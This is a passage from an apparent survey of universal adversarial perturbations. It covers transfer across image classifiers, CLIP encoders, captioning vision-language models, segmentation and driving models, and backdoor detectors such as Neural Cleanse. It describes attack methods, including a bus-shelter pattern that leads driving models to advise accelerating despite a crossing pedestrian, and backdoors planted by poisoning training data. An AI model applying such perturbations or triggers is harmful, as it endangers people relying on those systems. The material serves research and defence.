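If DeepFool missed nearby boundaries, the apparent closeness of "left" and "unknown" could be an artefact of the algorithm. In *Exploring Gaps in DeepFool in Search of More Effective Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano checked for missed boundaries in attacks on 6,000 speech recordings, 500 from each class.

At each step, the researchers also tried the directions that DeepFool computes for the other wrong classes but does not follow. In a local search, they took a step of the same length in each of these directions from the current point. In a global search, they returned to the original recording and tried alternative perturbations with the same total length as DeepFool's. They counted a gap whenever an alternative changed the label.

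For most classes, the local search found gaps for about 30% of recordings and the global search for less than 10%. Most of the local gaps appeared at DeepFool's final step, when the recording was already close to a boundary. The alternatives barely reduced the perturbation size, and they led to a different wrong class from DeepFool's for fewer than 1% of recordings.

Vadillo and colleagues give two possible explanations. DeepFool's flat approximation may be accurate for this model, or one boundary may be much closer to each recording than the others are. They support the second explanation by reporting that DeepFool sent recordings from most classes to one or two wrong classes more often than to the others. These target classes can differ depending on the original class, so they may be attractor classes without being dominant.

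The figure of less than 1% is also partly due to how the search chooses its directions. The direction for class j is the gradient of j's score minus the gradient of the original class's score, so every direction lowers the original class's score. Near a boundary, that alone may be enough to change the prediction to the closest competing class, even when the step targets a different one.

Class exclusion does not conflict with this result. The gap searches had to use steps of the same length as DeepFool's, whereas the restricted universal search could take longer ones. The universal budget was large enough to reach other classes, but a step only as long as the distance to the nearest boundary usually was not.

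### Many directions around one image

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* examines a wider neighbourhood. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, the researchers first looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then looked for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and continued until they had 50.

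The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. The table gives accuracy when a perturbation in the first or tenth direction is allowed a given ℓ2 norm. The networks have the same architecture but were trained differently.

| Largest ℓ2 norm | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
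|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

With ordinary training, a perturbation of norm 0.25 in the tenth direction still fools the network on almost 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Random combinations of the directions also usually lead to a nearby boundary, so the vulnerable directions around an image are not isolated from one another. An attacker who cannot use the best direction has many others that are nearly as good, at least for a single image.

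The researchers also recorded which wrong class each of the 50 directions led to and calculated the entropy of these labels for each original class. The entropy is 0 if all directions lead to the same class, and would be 2.20 if they led equally often to all nine wrong classes (using natural logarithms, as the paper presumably does). The table gives the results for two architectures.

| Original class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet-70, ordinary | WideResNet-70, adversarial |
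|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |
| Average | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

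An entropy of 1.52 corresponds to between four and five equally common classes, and 1.70 to between five and six. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes with ResNet-50 but for only six with the larger network. For "cat", it rose with one network and fell with the other. The figures for individual classes are unreliable because there are only ten images per class. The average increase for the larger network is also small.

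A typical image is therefore close to several wrong classes. This fits the exclusion experiment, in which another class became dominant when "left" was forbidden. One class can still dominate, because the entropy is measured over many directions around each image, and dominance requires only one direction that leads many images to the same class. For example, all images could share one such direction while their 49 other directions lead to other classes.

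Adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter near the images. Gupta and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on MNIST. They collected points on each boundary between two digits and tried to fit a single flat surface through them. The fit was good (an R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network, but for none in the adversarially trained one. Both results can be true, because a boundary can be nearly flat around each image but face in different directions near different images, so that no single flat surface fits all the points. This would make universal perturbations less effective, since they depend on a common direction. But the datasets and methods differ too much to tell whether this explains the two results.

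### Excluding a direction and excluding a class

Class exclusion forbids steps towards the boundaries of a listed class, whatever direction those steps take. The CIFAR-10 search instead forbids movement along directions it has already used, but allows any wrong class. In the toy classifier, both restrictions have the same effect because B has only one boundary normal for inputs in A. Forbidding either B or the direction (1, 0) leaves vertical steps towards C.

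In a deep network, many directions can push inputs towards the same class. The 50 leading singular vectors for the speech features are perpendicular to one another, yet for 42 of them, more than half of the resulting errors were predictions of "left" or "unknown". Forbidding one of these directions would probably leave both classes dominant. Forbidding a class still leaves its directions available, since a step towards "up" can also favour "left".

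Jetley and colleagues tried removing many directions at once by shrinking images and enlarging them again, which destroys fine detail. They took DeepFool perturbations that had fooled AlexNet on each of 2,000 ImageNet images and resized the perturbed images before classification. The table shows how often the label changed with the perturbations at their original length and with lengthened versions.

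| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Original length | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no change) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Even ten times the original length was less than 3% of the average image's norm. The resizing itself may cause some label changes, which could be why the rate at the original length rises as the images shrink. When the researchers computed new perturbations using only the remaining directions, the attack was as effective as before. These perturbations were made for single images, but the outcome resembles that of class exclusion, since removing some options left others that worked. To remove all the vulnerable directions, a designer would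 have to remove those that the network uses to recognise images.

A direct test of dominance would combine the two restrictions. Researchers could start with a universal perturbation that leads to "left", search for another whose effect on the features is perpendicular to the first, and repeat this many times. If the perturbations kept leading to "left", the class would have many shared directions, whereas if "left" soon disappeared, its dominance would depend on only a few. The restriction would have to apply to the features rather than the waveform, because a slightly delayed copy of the same sound can be perpendicular to the original.

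### Geometry and features

The feature explanation, in which the perturbation itself carries evidence for a class, is compatible with the geometric one, and the sum that Jetley and colleagues found connects them. If moving along a direction adds the same amount to a class's score for every image, the network responds to that direction as a feature of the class. The same response brings the class's boundary, where its score ties with another class's, close to many images at once.

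The feature and geometric accounts can still make different predictions when the sum is a poor approximation. The feature account uses the label of the perturbation alone, which is a measurement at a single point far from most real inputs. The geometric account uses distances and curvature near the inputs. If a perturbation received the label "up" on its own but sent most recordings to "left", the local geometry would be the better guide. Vadillo and colleagues propose uniting the two approaches in future work. Measuring the speech model's score curves along its leading directions would be a good start. Curves with the same shape for all recordings would mean that the two accounts agree, and differences between the curves would show where the accounts disagree.

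Neither account yet derives the dominant class from the training data. Directions, curvature and sensitivity are all properties of the finished network.

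## Transfer to other models and to systems without class labels

In most of the experiments so far, researchers computed and tested each perturbation on the same network. Transfer, or universality across models, is separate from universality across inputs. A perturbation can fool one network on nearly every image but have little effect on another network, while one made for a single photograph can fool ten networks on that photograph but fail on other images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats the two as separate kinds of transfer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they generalized, to some extent, across both images and networks.

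### Transfer between image classifiers

The 2016 paper "Universal adversarial perturbations" computed one perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and tested each on the other five. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled every other network on at least 53.6% of the images, and the VGG-16 perturbation on at least 55.8%. The GoogLeNet perturbation transferred worst, fooling the other networks on 39.2% to 46.2% of the images. Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design. The VGG-16 and VGG-19 perturbations each fooled the other network on about 73% of the images, and the rates between VGG-F and CaffeNet were 72% and 74%. No other transfer rate exceeded 64%.

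All six networks had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that such tests unintentionally help the attacker, who knows the target's training data and number of classes. High transfer rates between ImageNet networks may therefore overstate the threat to a model the attacker knows nothing about.

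An attacker can prepare for an unknown network by fooling several known ones at once. Mopuri and colleagues trained their generator network on the summed losses of VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, then tested its perturbations on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The mean fooling rate on these three was 76.40%, while generators trained on only one of the four networks reached between 60.15% and 71.26%. The 71.26% figure, for VGG-16, is doubtful because the paper's results for individual pairs of networks average 64.4%. The gain over the best single network is therefore between 5 and 12 points. Each test network also had a close relative among the four training networks (ResNet-152 and ResNet-50, for example), so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar designs.

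A generator trained to fool many networks at once is somewhat weaker against each. One trained on seven networks fooled them on 80.1% of images on average, compared with 88.0% for seven separate generators. Training on more images improves transfer. When the training set for a ResNet-152 generator grew from 1,000 to 50,000 images, its fooling rate rose from 61.5% to 91.2% on ResNet-152 and from 39.5% to 67.5% on three other networks.

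### Whether the dominant class carries over

These fooling rates don't show which labels the second network assigns. Suppose a second toy classifier has the same boundaries as the first, but with the labels of regions B and C swapped. The vector (0.61, 0) fools both classifiers on all three inputs, but the dominant class is B for one and C for the other.

No published study appears to have compared the dominant class of one universal perturbation on two image classifiers. The nearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who found different dominant classes for VGG-16 ("sock") and VGG-19 ("common iguana"). Perturbations transfer well between these two architectures, so similar networks can evidently have different dominant classes. But each network had its own perturbation, and nobody reported which classes VGG-19 predicts under the perturbation that makes VGG-16 predict "sock".

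Targeted attacks on single images suggest that labels transfer poorly between models. The 2023 survey describes making another model predict a specific class as much harder than making it misclassify. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), targeted perturbations computed on ResNet-50 made four vision transformers predict the chosen class only 3.1% to 16.2% of the time on average, depending on the attack. Universal perturbations might do better, since Park and colleagues found that they contain recognisable shapes from the target class, which a second network could also detect. Researchers could settle this for existing perturbations by counting the labels each network assigns to the perturbed images.

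### CLIP and the choice of labels

The best evidence comes from models that have no fixed classes. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that are trained together. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes a caption for every class, such as "an image of a ship". The predicted class is the one whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding. The user can therefore replace the list of classes without changing the model.

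Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, look for one perturbation that disrupts many such encoders. Their search needs no labels and solves

minimise the average of sim( f(x + v), f(x) ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 12/255,

where f is an image encoder, sim is the cosine similarity and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The search has a pool of up to 64 encoders but uses only a few at each step. It picks those with the highest values of

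Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity that encoder i still finds between the clean and perturbed images, nᵢ is the number of times the search has used that encoder, and n is the total over all encoders. The first term favours encoders that the perturbation hardly fools, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried.

They tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pool, using eight image collections. They measured success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. This measure differs from the fooling rate, but a single dominant class limits it in the same way, to at most 90% on CIFAR-10.

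The average success rate was 48.4% with one encoder and rose to 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Most of the improvement comes from having many encoders, since picking them at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days of processor time instead of 8.

Four of the nine test encoders were trained on datasets that some encoders in the largest pool had also used. OpenAI trained the other five on a dataset that no encoder in the pool had used.

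For one of the OpenAI encoders, Huang and colleagues also recorded the most common labels under a perturbation from their search.

| Image collection | Most common labels under the perturbation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals) | ray (99.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | ship (87.6%), airplane (8.6%) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ice warning (76.0%), stop (4.3%) |
| SUN397 (places) | cheese factory (30.7%), trench (10.7%) |
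| ImageNet | jay (18.0%), dust jacket (3.4%) |
| Food101 (dishes) | cheese plate (16.7%), grilled cheese sandwich (14.6%) |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | Bentley Arnage (9.8%), Honda Odyssey (8.0%) |

A perturbation can thus have a dominant class on a model that was not used in the search. It is unknown whether the encoders in the pool would have produced the same labels.

Image quality may help explain the differences in concentration. The CIFAR photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so after enlargement they have little fine detail to interfere with the perturbation. The number of classes doesn't explain the differences, because CIFAR-100 and Food101 have almost equally many.

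Huang and colleagues conclude that their perturbations do not consistently steer the encoder towards a specific class. This holds across the collections, but the labels are not arbitrary. "Cheese" is the most common label for both dishes and places, and "cheesecake" receives another 12.4% of the dishes. One explanation is that the perturbation moves many images towards the same region of embedding space, and the dominant class is the available caption nearest to that region. The labels are only indirect evidence of this, but the average similarity between the embeddings of different perturbed images would be a direct measure.

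An attacker can also choose the region. Huang and colleagues ran targeted searches that maximise the similarity between perturbed images and a chosen text, then added that text to each list of classes. With the largest pool, the nine unseen encoders assigned the chosen text to 57.2% of ImageNet images and 99.8% of CIFAR-100 images. The average over the eight collections was 80.4%. These rates are far above the 3% to 16% for the single-image attacks, although those attacks used one source network and crossed from a convolutional network to transformers. A chosen label transfers well, at least for encoders of this type. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) also study targeted universal attacks with CLIP in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*.

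### Models that write captions

Many vision-language models pass the output of a CLIP-type encoder to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. Huang and colleagues tested their perturbations on four such models. The table shows the share of its original score that each model lost with perturbations from the largest pool. The targeted figures are averages over ten target texts.

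| Model | Image encoder | Captions, untargeted | Captions, targeted | Question answering, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 40.2% | 17.6% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 52.2% | 53.7% |

The damage can differ greatly between models with the same type of encoder. Choosing a target made the captions worse for three of the four models, but on ImageNet classifiers, fixing the target in advance lowered the fooling rate.

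The counterpart of a dominant class here would be a caption that the models produce for many different images. Huang and colleagues show the captions that the four models produced for three photographs with an untargeted perturbation, but they do not count captions. Eight of the 12 captions mention the cover of a book or an album, although the photographs show landscapes and a building by a lake, possibly because the perturbations contain marks that look like writing. "Dust jacket" was also the second most common ImageNet label. The 12 captions were chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how common the pattern is.

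The targeted perturbations made captions match the subject of the target text more reliably than its wording. When the target text described a shark flying over a bridge, the models described sharks above a city or in front of a skyscraper. For photographs from COCO, the average overlap with the target wording was only 11 to 18 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) makes the captioning model BLIP likely to write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. It places one fixed pattern, optimized for that caption, on a few small squares of every image. The attack limits the number of squares but not how much their pixels change, so the pattern need not be faint. Parekh computed the patterns from 20 photographs and tested them on 50 others. With 7 of 577 squares changed, about 1.2% of the image, the average success rates for three groups of words were 94% to 96%.

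Some words were much easier targets than others, as with classes. With three squares, the success rate was 80% for "bottle" and 10% for "wires". With seven, it was at least 82% for every word. In the published examples, the caption contains the target word but not always the whole target sentence, so the attacker controls the word more reliably than the rest of the caption. Parekh tested only BLIP, with full access to the model, so the results don't show whether the attack transfers to other models.

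Universal attacks also exist for chat models, where a fixed piece of text plays the role of the perturbation.

### Following an object through a video

A video segmentation model predicts a mask, the set of pixels that belong to an object. The user points out the object in the first frame, for example with a box, and the model stores a description of it in memory to find it again in later frames. Earlier attacks aimed to make the mask empty. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) point out in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* that an empty mask can still leave a faint trace of the object in the memory, which lets the model recover the object later.

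Their search attacks the memory with two losses. In the first frame, it pulls the stored description towards the one the model would store if no object were marked, and pushes it away from the correct one. In later frames, it minimises

(1/(hwc)) Σ ‖A(p) − μ‖²,

where A(p) is the list of c features at position p after the model has consulted its memory, μ is their average over the frame, and the sum covers all h × w positions. If every position has the same features, nothing marks where the object is.

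The search finds one perturbation to add to every frame, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. Shen and colleagues computed it on one set of videos and tested it on others, using SAM 3, a segmentation model from 2025. On the DAVIS17 videos, a score that combines overlap with the correct mask and accuracy at its edges fell from 92.2 to 8.4. The best earlier attack reduced it to 55.4. Both losses were needed to reach 8.4, since searches that used only one left scores of 26.2 and 28.9.

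A perturbation computed with one way of indicating the object also worked with others. The perturbation computed with masks reduced the score to 7.1 when the user marked a point and 7.6 when the user drew a box. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the memory, which stores nearly the same description whichever method the user chooses (cosine similarities of 0.98 or more). The features the model uses to draw the mask differ more, with similarities between 0.61 and 0.86.

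This is transfer between types of input, not between models. The attack also succeeded on five other segmentation models, but Shen and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each. The closest equivalent of a dominant class is the "no object" state, which the attackers chose when they wrote the loss. The score does not measure how often the model reaches that state, because the score falls both when the mask is empty and when it is in the wrong place.

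### Driving models

Some driving models turn camera images directly into a steering angle and an acceleration. There is no label to change, so an attack counts as successful if the output moves by more than a chosen threshold. For one output m, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, minimise

(1/β) · exp( −d · (m(x + v) − m(x)) / β ),

where d is +1 or −1 depending on the direction in which the attacker wants to push the output, and β controls how sharply the loss changes. The search adds the losses for steering and acceleration and keeps adjusting their weights so that neither output gets all the attention.

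Each pixel could change by at most 2 or 5 of its 256 brightness levels. The average steering error was 29.2° for CILRS, 25.6° for CILR and 3.54° for MotionTransformer. These perturbations are universal only in a narrow sense, because the search computes each one for a single video, and the 14 videos had 15 to 66 frames each. The frames were also recorded in advance. In a moving car, a wrong turn would change what the camera records next, which could correct the error or make it worse.

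The attacker sets the output's preferred direction through d. An untargeted version of the attack that rewards any large change could show whether a model is easier to push left or right, which would be closer to the question of dominant classes.

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested transfer between driving models that answer in words. In a simulator, they displayed a pattern on a bus shelter near a crosswalk. The pattern could use any printable colour and took up 5% to 7% of the image's width at the moment of decision. The search for the pattern needed only the models' answers. A pedestrian was crossing, but the search rewarded answers close in meaning to a target sentence telling the driver to accelerate because the road was clear.

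The table gives the share of frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action.

| Pattern made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

A pattern made for one model led the others to give the same unsafe advice in most frames, so the target carries over to other models. The rates include any frames in which a model would have given that advice without the pattern.

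The pattern made for all three models was less successful on every model than the one made for LeapVAD alone, even on the two models the LeapVAD pattern wasn't made for. On ImageNet and CLIP, by contrast, using many networks improved results. A search that learns only from the models' answers may have difficulty finding one pattern that works on all three. Each combination had only five test drives, so small differences mean little.

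Fernandez and colleagues argue that a shared type of image encoder drives transfer. Part of their evidence is that the LeapVAD pattern kept 91% of its success on Dolphins, which they group with LeapVAD as CLIP-based, but only 85% on OmniDrive, which has a different encoder. The 85% appears to be an error. They define this measure as success on the new model divided by success on the original one, and 72.1% divided by 71.7% is slightly more than 100%, so the pattern transferred better to OmniDrive than to Dolphins.

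## Using class-by-class perturbations to diagnose a model

A search for a universal perturbation aimed at one class can measure a model as well as attack it. The speech experiments fixed the size of the perturbation and measured how many recordings reached each class. An alternative is to fix the share of inputs that must reach the class and measure how small the perturbation can be. In the toy classifier, the shortest vector that takes all three inputs as far as B has length 0.6, compared with 1.2 for C. Listing this length for each class shows which classes are easy to reach. This requires only the model and some ordinary inputs, so it is useful for checking models that someone else trained, especially for finding backdoors.

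### A planted shortcut

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model assigns inputs that carry a particular pattern, the trigger, to a target class the attacker chose, and labels other inputs normally. In the simplest method, the attacker stamps the trigger on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target class. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) did this to 10% to 20% of the training images in four datasets, using a white square that covered about 1% of the picture. The models then assigned more than 97% of test images with the square to the target class, and their accuracy on normal images fell by at most 2.6 points.

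The toy classifier shows why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. We can add one by giving the classifier a third coordinate x3, which is 0 for every normal input, and changing C's score to x2 − 1 + 10·x3. Normal inputs keep their labels, so tests on them don't detect the change. But a vector of length 0.12, almost entirely along x3, is enough to move all three inputs to C. C used to be twice as far away as B and is now a fifth as far.

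A trigger therefore acts like a universal perturbation whose dominant class the attacker chose during training. (Defenders sometimes plant such shortcuts themselves, as traps for attackers.)

### How Neural Cleanse works

If a trigger of a certain size sends every input to class t, the smallest pattern that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so the smallest pattern for t should be much smaller than those for other classes. Neural Cleanse looks for such a class in four steps:

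1. Choose a class t, a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered pixel is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely.
2. Adjust m and Δ to minimise the cross-entropy for class t plus λ times the sum of the mask values. The weight λ changes during the search so that more than 99% of the images reach t while the mask stays small.
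3. Repeat this for every class and record the sum of each final mask as its size.
4. Flag any class whose size is abnormally small.

The last step uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

For normally distributed sizes, the constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its size is below the median.

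Here is an invented example with ten classes.

| Class | Pattern size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 47 | 6 | 0.7 |
| C | 61 | 8 | 1.0 |
| D | 12 | 41 | 5.0 |
| E | 49 | 4 | 0.5 |
| F | 66 | 13 | 1.6 |
| G | 52 | 1 | 0.1 |
| H | 58 | 5 | 0.6 |
| I | 44 | 9 | 1.1 |
| J | 56 | 3 | 0.4 |

The median size is 53 and the MAD is 5.5, so the denominator is 8.15. Only D is flagged. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, D would score just 2.6, because its own extreme value inflates the standard deviation. A few extreme values hardly change the MAD.

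Wang and colleagues tested six models with backdoors, four of their own and two face recognition models from an earlier attack. The target class had an index above 3 in all six, while no class in the clean versions reached 2. In their own four models, the recovered patterns looked similar to the planted squares and appeared in the same place. In the other two, they were six to eleven times smaller than the real triggers and appeared in a different part of the image. The method finds the smallest change that moves images into a class, which may not be the trigger the attacker uses.

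### Clean models have easy classes too

Suppose class D's pattern in the example had a size of 34 instead of 12. The median and the MAD would stay the same, and D's index would be 2.3. Neural Cleanse would flag D, but a class's pattern can be that much smaller than the others without any tampering.

Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks, which they describe as changes tailored to one image that fail on others. This description leaves out universal perturbations. The search in steps 1 and 2 is a search for a targeted universal perturbation that measures the perturbation by the size of a mask instead of its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. It can return a pattern for every class of every model, so only the patterns' sizes can suggest that someone planted one.

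A cut-off of 2 can also flag clean classes by chance. If the sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the cut-off. Roughly one in five clean ten-class models would then have at least one flagged class, and a clean model with 1,283 classes would have about 29. In a face recognition model with that many classes, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target, but it flagged none in the clean version. This suggests that real sizes don't follow the normal distribution closely, so the cut-off is only a rule of thumb.

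Some clean models have shortcuts as short as planted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet that nobody had knowingly tampered with, and found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard VGG-16 assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. The planted trigger they compared it with covered 4.6%. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patches succeeded 88% of the time on average, and at least 75% of the time on every model. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed a film-review model's verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

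The total of 315 needs some care because Tao and colleagues counted a natural backdoor if it was no larger than a planted one of the same type, and some types are very large. One type replaces half of the picture with half of one from another class, which worked 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models and would probably confuse people too. The small patches are better evidence, and Neural Cleanse, which looks only for patches, found 24 of the natural backdoors.

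Other researchers have built natural backdoors that work almost every time. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports success rates of 99.2% on a clean CIFAR-10 model and 99.3% on a clean traffic sign model. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse could produce a highly successful trigger for any class of the paper's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, whether or not the class had a backdoor, and that the trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

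That picture suggests that many natural backdoors contain features the model uses to recognise the class, as Park and colleagues found for targeted universal perturbations. Tao and colleagues consider the training data the main cause of these backdoors. They computed natural backdoors on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on models with different architectures, where most still worked more than 70% of the time. The models had probably learned the same superficial features from the same training images.

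The training method can also contribute to trigger-like patterns in a model's perturbations. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) studies a failure of fast adversarial training in which a model overfits to the perturbations used to train it. The paper finds trigger-like patterns in a small part of the perturbations computed for such models, and argues that the failure is related to a backdoor.

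### Telling a trigger from a universal perturbation

Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations by how much each may change the image. A universal perturbation has to be hard to see, whereas a backdoor trigger can be obvious as long as people still recognise the picture. This distinction doesn't help a defender decide whether someone planted the pattern.

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) use a more helpful criterion, the pattern's effect on a clean model. A universal perturbation works on a model that nobody has tampered with, while a genuine trigger should have almost no effect on one. They call a trigger weak if adding it to inputs raises the share that a clean model classifies as the target by no more than a small margin, typically ten percentage points.

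Wang and Zhao applied this test to attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a teacher with a backdoor and hopes that students will inherit it. An earlier attack of this kind, ADBA, had high reported success rates, so they also tried its trigger on clean models. The table shows how often each trigger made the teacher predict the target class.

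| Dataset and trigger | Clean teacher | Teacher with backdoor | Teacher's accuracy, clean → with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 94.4% | 97.6% | 90.6% → 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, weak trigger | 4.9% | 99.97% | 90.6% → 88.0% |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 1.2% | 90.1% | 74.1% → 27.3% |
| ImageNet-50, weak trigger | 5.8% | 99.9% | 74.1% → 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, planting the backdoor added only three points to what the ADBA trigger achieved without it. With the standard form of distillation, the trigger worked slightly better on students of a clean teacher (95% to 96%) than on students of the backdoored one (92% to 96%). The CIFAR-10 attack was therefore mostly a universal perturbation. On ImageNet-50, a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the same method produced a trigger that did nothing to a clean model, so the backdoor there was real, though it ruined the teacher's accuracy. Because the same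 attack can produce either kind of pattern, researchers have to test each trigger on a clean model.

Wang and Zhao make a weak trigger by running the usual search for a targeted universal perturbation, but they stop pushing towards the target whenever the success rate on the clean teacher exceeds a small limit. They then fine-tune the teacher on images with this trigger, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

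The criterion is based on how a suspect model would differ from a clean copy. A defender usually has only the suspect model, so they have to find a substitute for the clean copy.

### How later detectors deal with natural backdoors

One substitute is a repaired version of the suspect model. *Pick your Poison* proposes repairing the model in a way that should remove any backdoor, then using the repaired model to guide the search for a trigger. A pattern that still works after the repair is more likely to be natural.

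Another option is a stricter outlier test. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches for a separate pattern for each pair of original and target classes and flags a pair only if its deviation exceeds seven times the MAD. This test caught every planted pair on CIFAR-10, except in attacks that gave each class a different target or slightly warped the whole picture. But the threshold has to suit the models, and a high one will miss large triggers. Wang and colleagues found that even their lower threshold missed white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture.

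Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, examine what the pattern consists of. They give the example of a clean ImageNet model in which a patch of 25 × 25 pixels, showing something like the eye and beak of a junco, turns 78% of hummingbird images into "junco". Such a patch uses the same features that separate the two birds. Their method checks for this in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of internal features that separates the original class from the target class. Swapping these features between an image of each class must swap both labels.
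2. Find the smallest set that separates images of the original class from the same images with the pattern added, again by swapping.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, treat the pattern as natural. If they don't, treat it as planted.

The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can change a label by hiding features of the original class instead of adding features of the target.

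Liu and colleagues added this check to ABS, a scanner that guesses likely target classes from the behaviour of internal neurons and then searches for patches. They tested it on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In *Universal Soldier* (2023), Xu, Ersoy and colleagues start directly from universal perturbations. They run the 2016 search on 300 images with a fixed target, then shrink the result to the pixels that matter most. In one model with a planted trigger, the final pattern for the trigger's target class had a size of 4.5, while those for the other classes averaged 53.8.

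The table gives the error rates for patch triggers.

| Detector | Models | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | TrojAI round 2 | 218 of 552 (39%) | 254 of 276 (92%) |
| ABS with EX-RAY | TrojAI round 2 | 19 of 552 (3%) | 198 of 276 (72%) |
| ABS | TrojAI round 4 | 355 of 504 (70%) | 137 of 143 (96%) |
| ABS with EX-RAY | TrojAI round 4 | 53 of 504 (11%) | 105 of 143 (73%) |
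| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 of 50 | 93 of 100 |
| Universal Soldier | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 of 50 | 98 of 100 |

The competition models were much harder to diagnose than the CIFAR-10 models, probably because of their classes. The competition models classified invented traffic signs, some of which differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so a natural pattern could be as small as a planted one. In round 4, the organisers also supplied only two to five clean images per class, and a pattern that works on so few is easy to find. None of the 50 clean CIFAR-10 models produced a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

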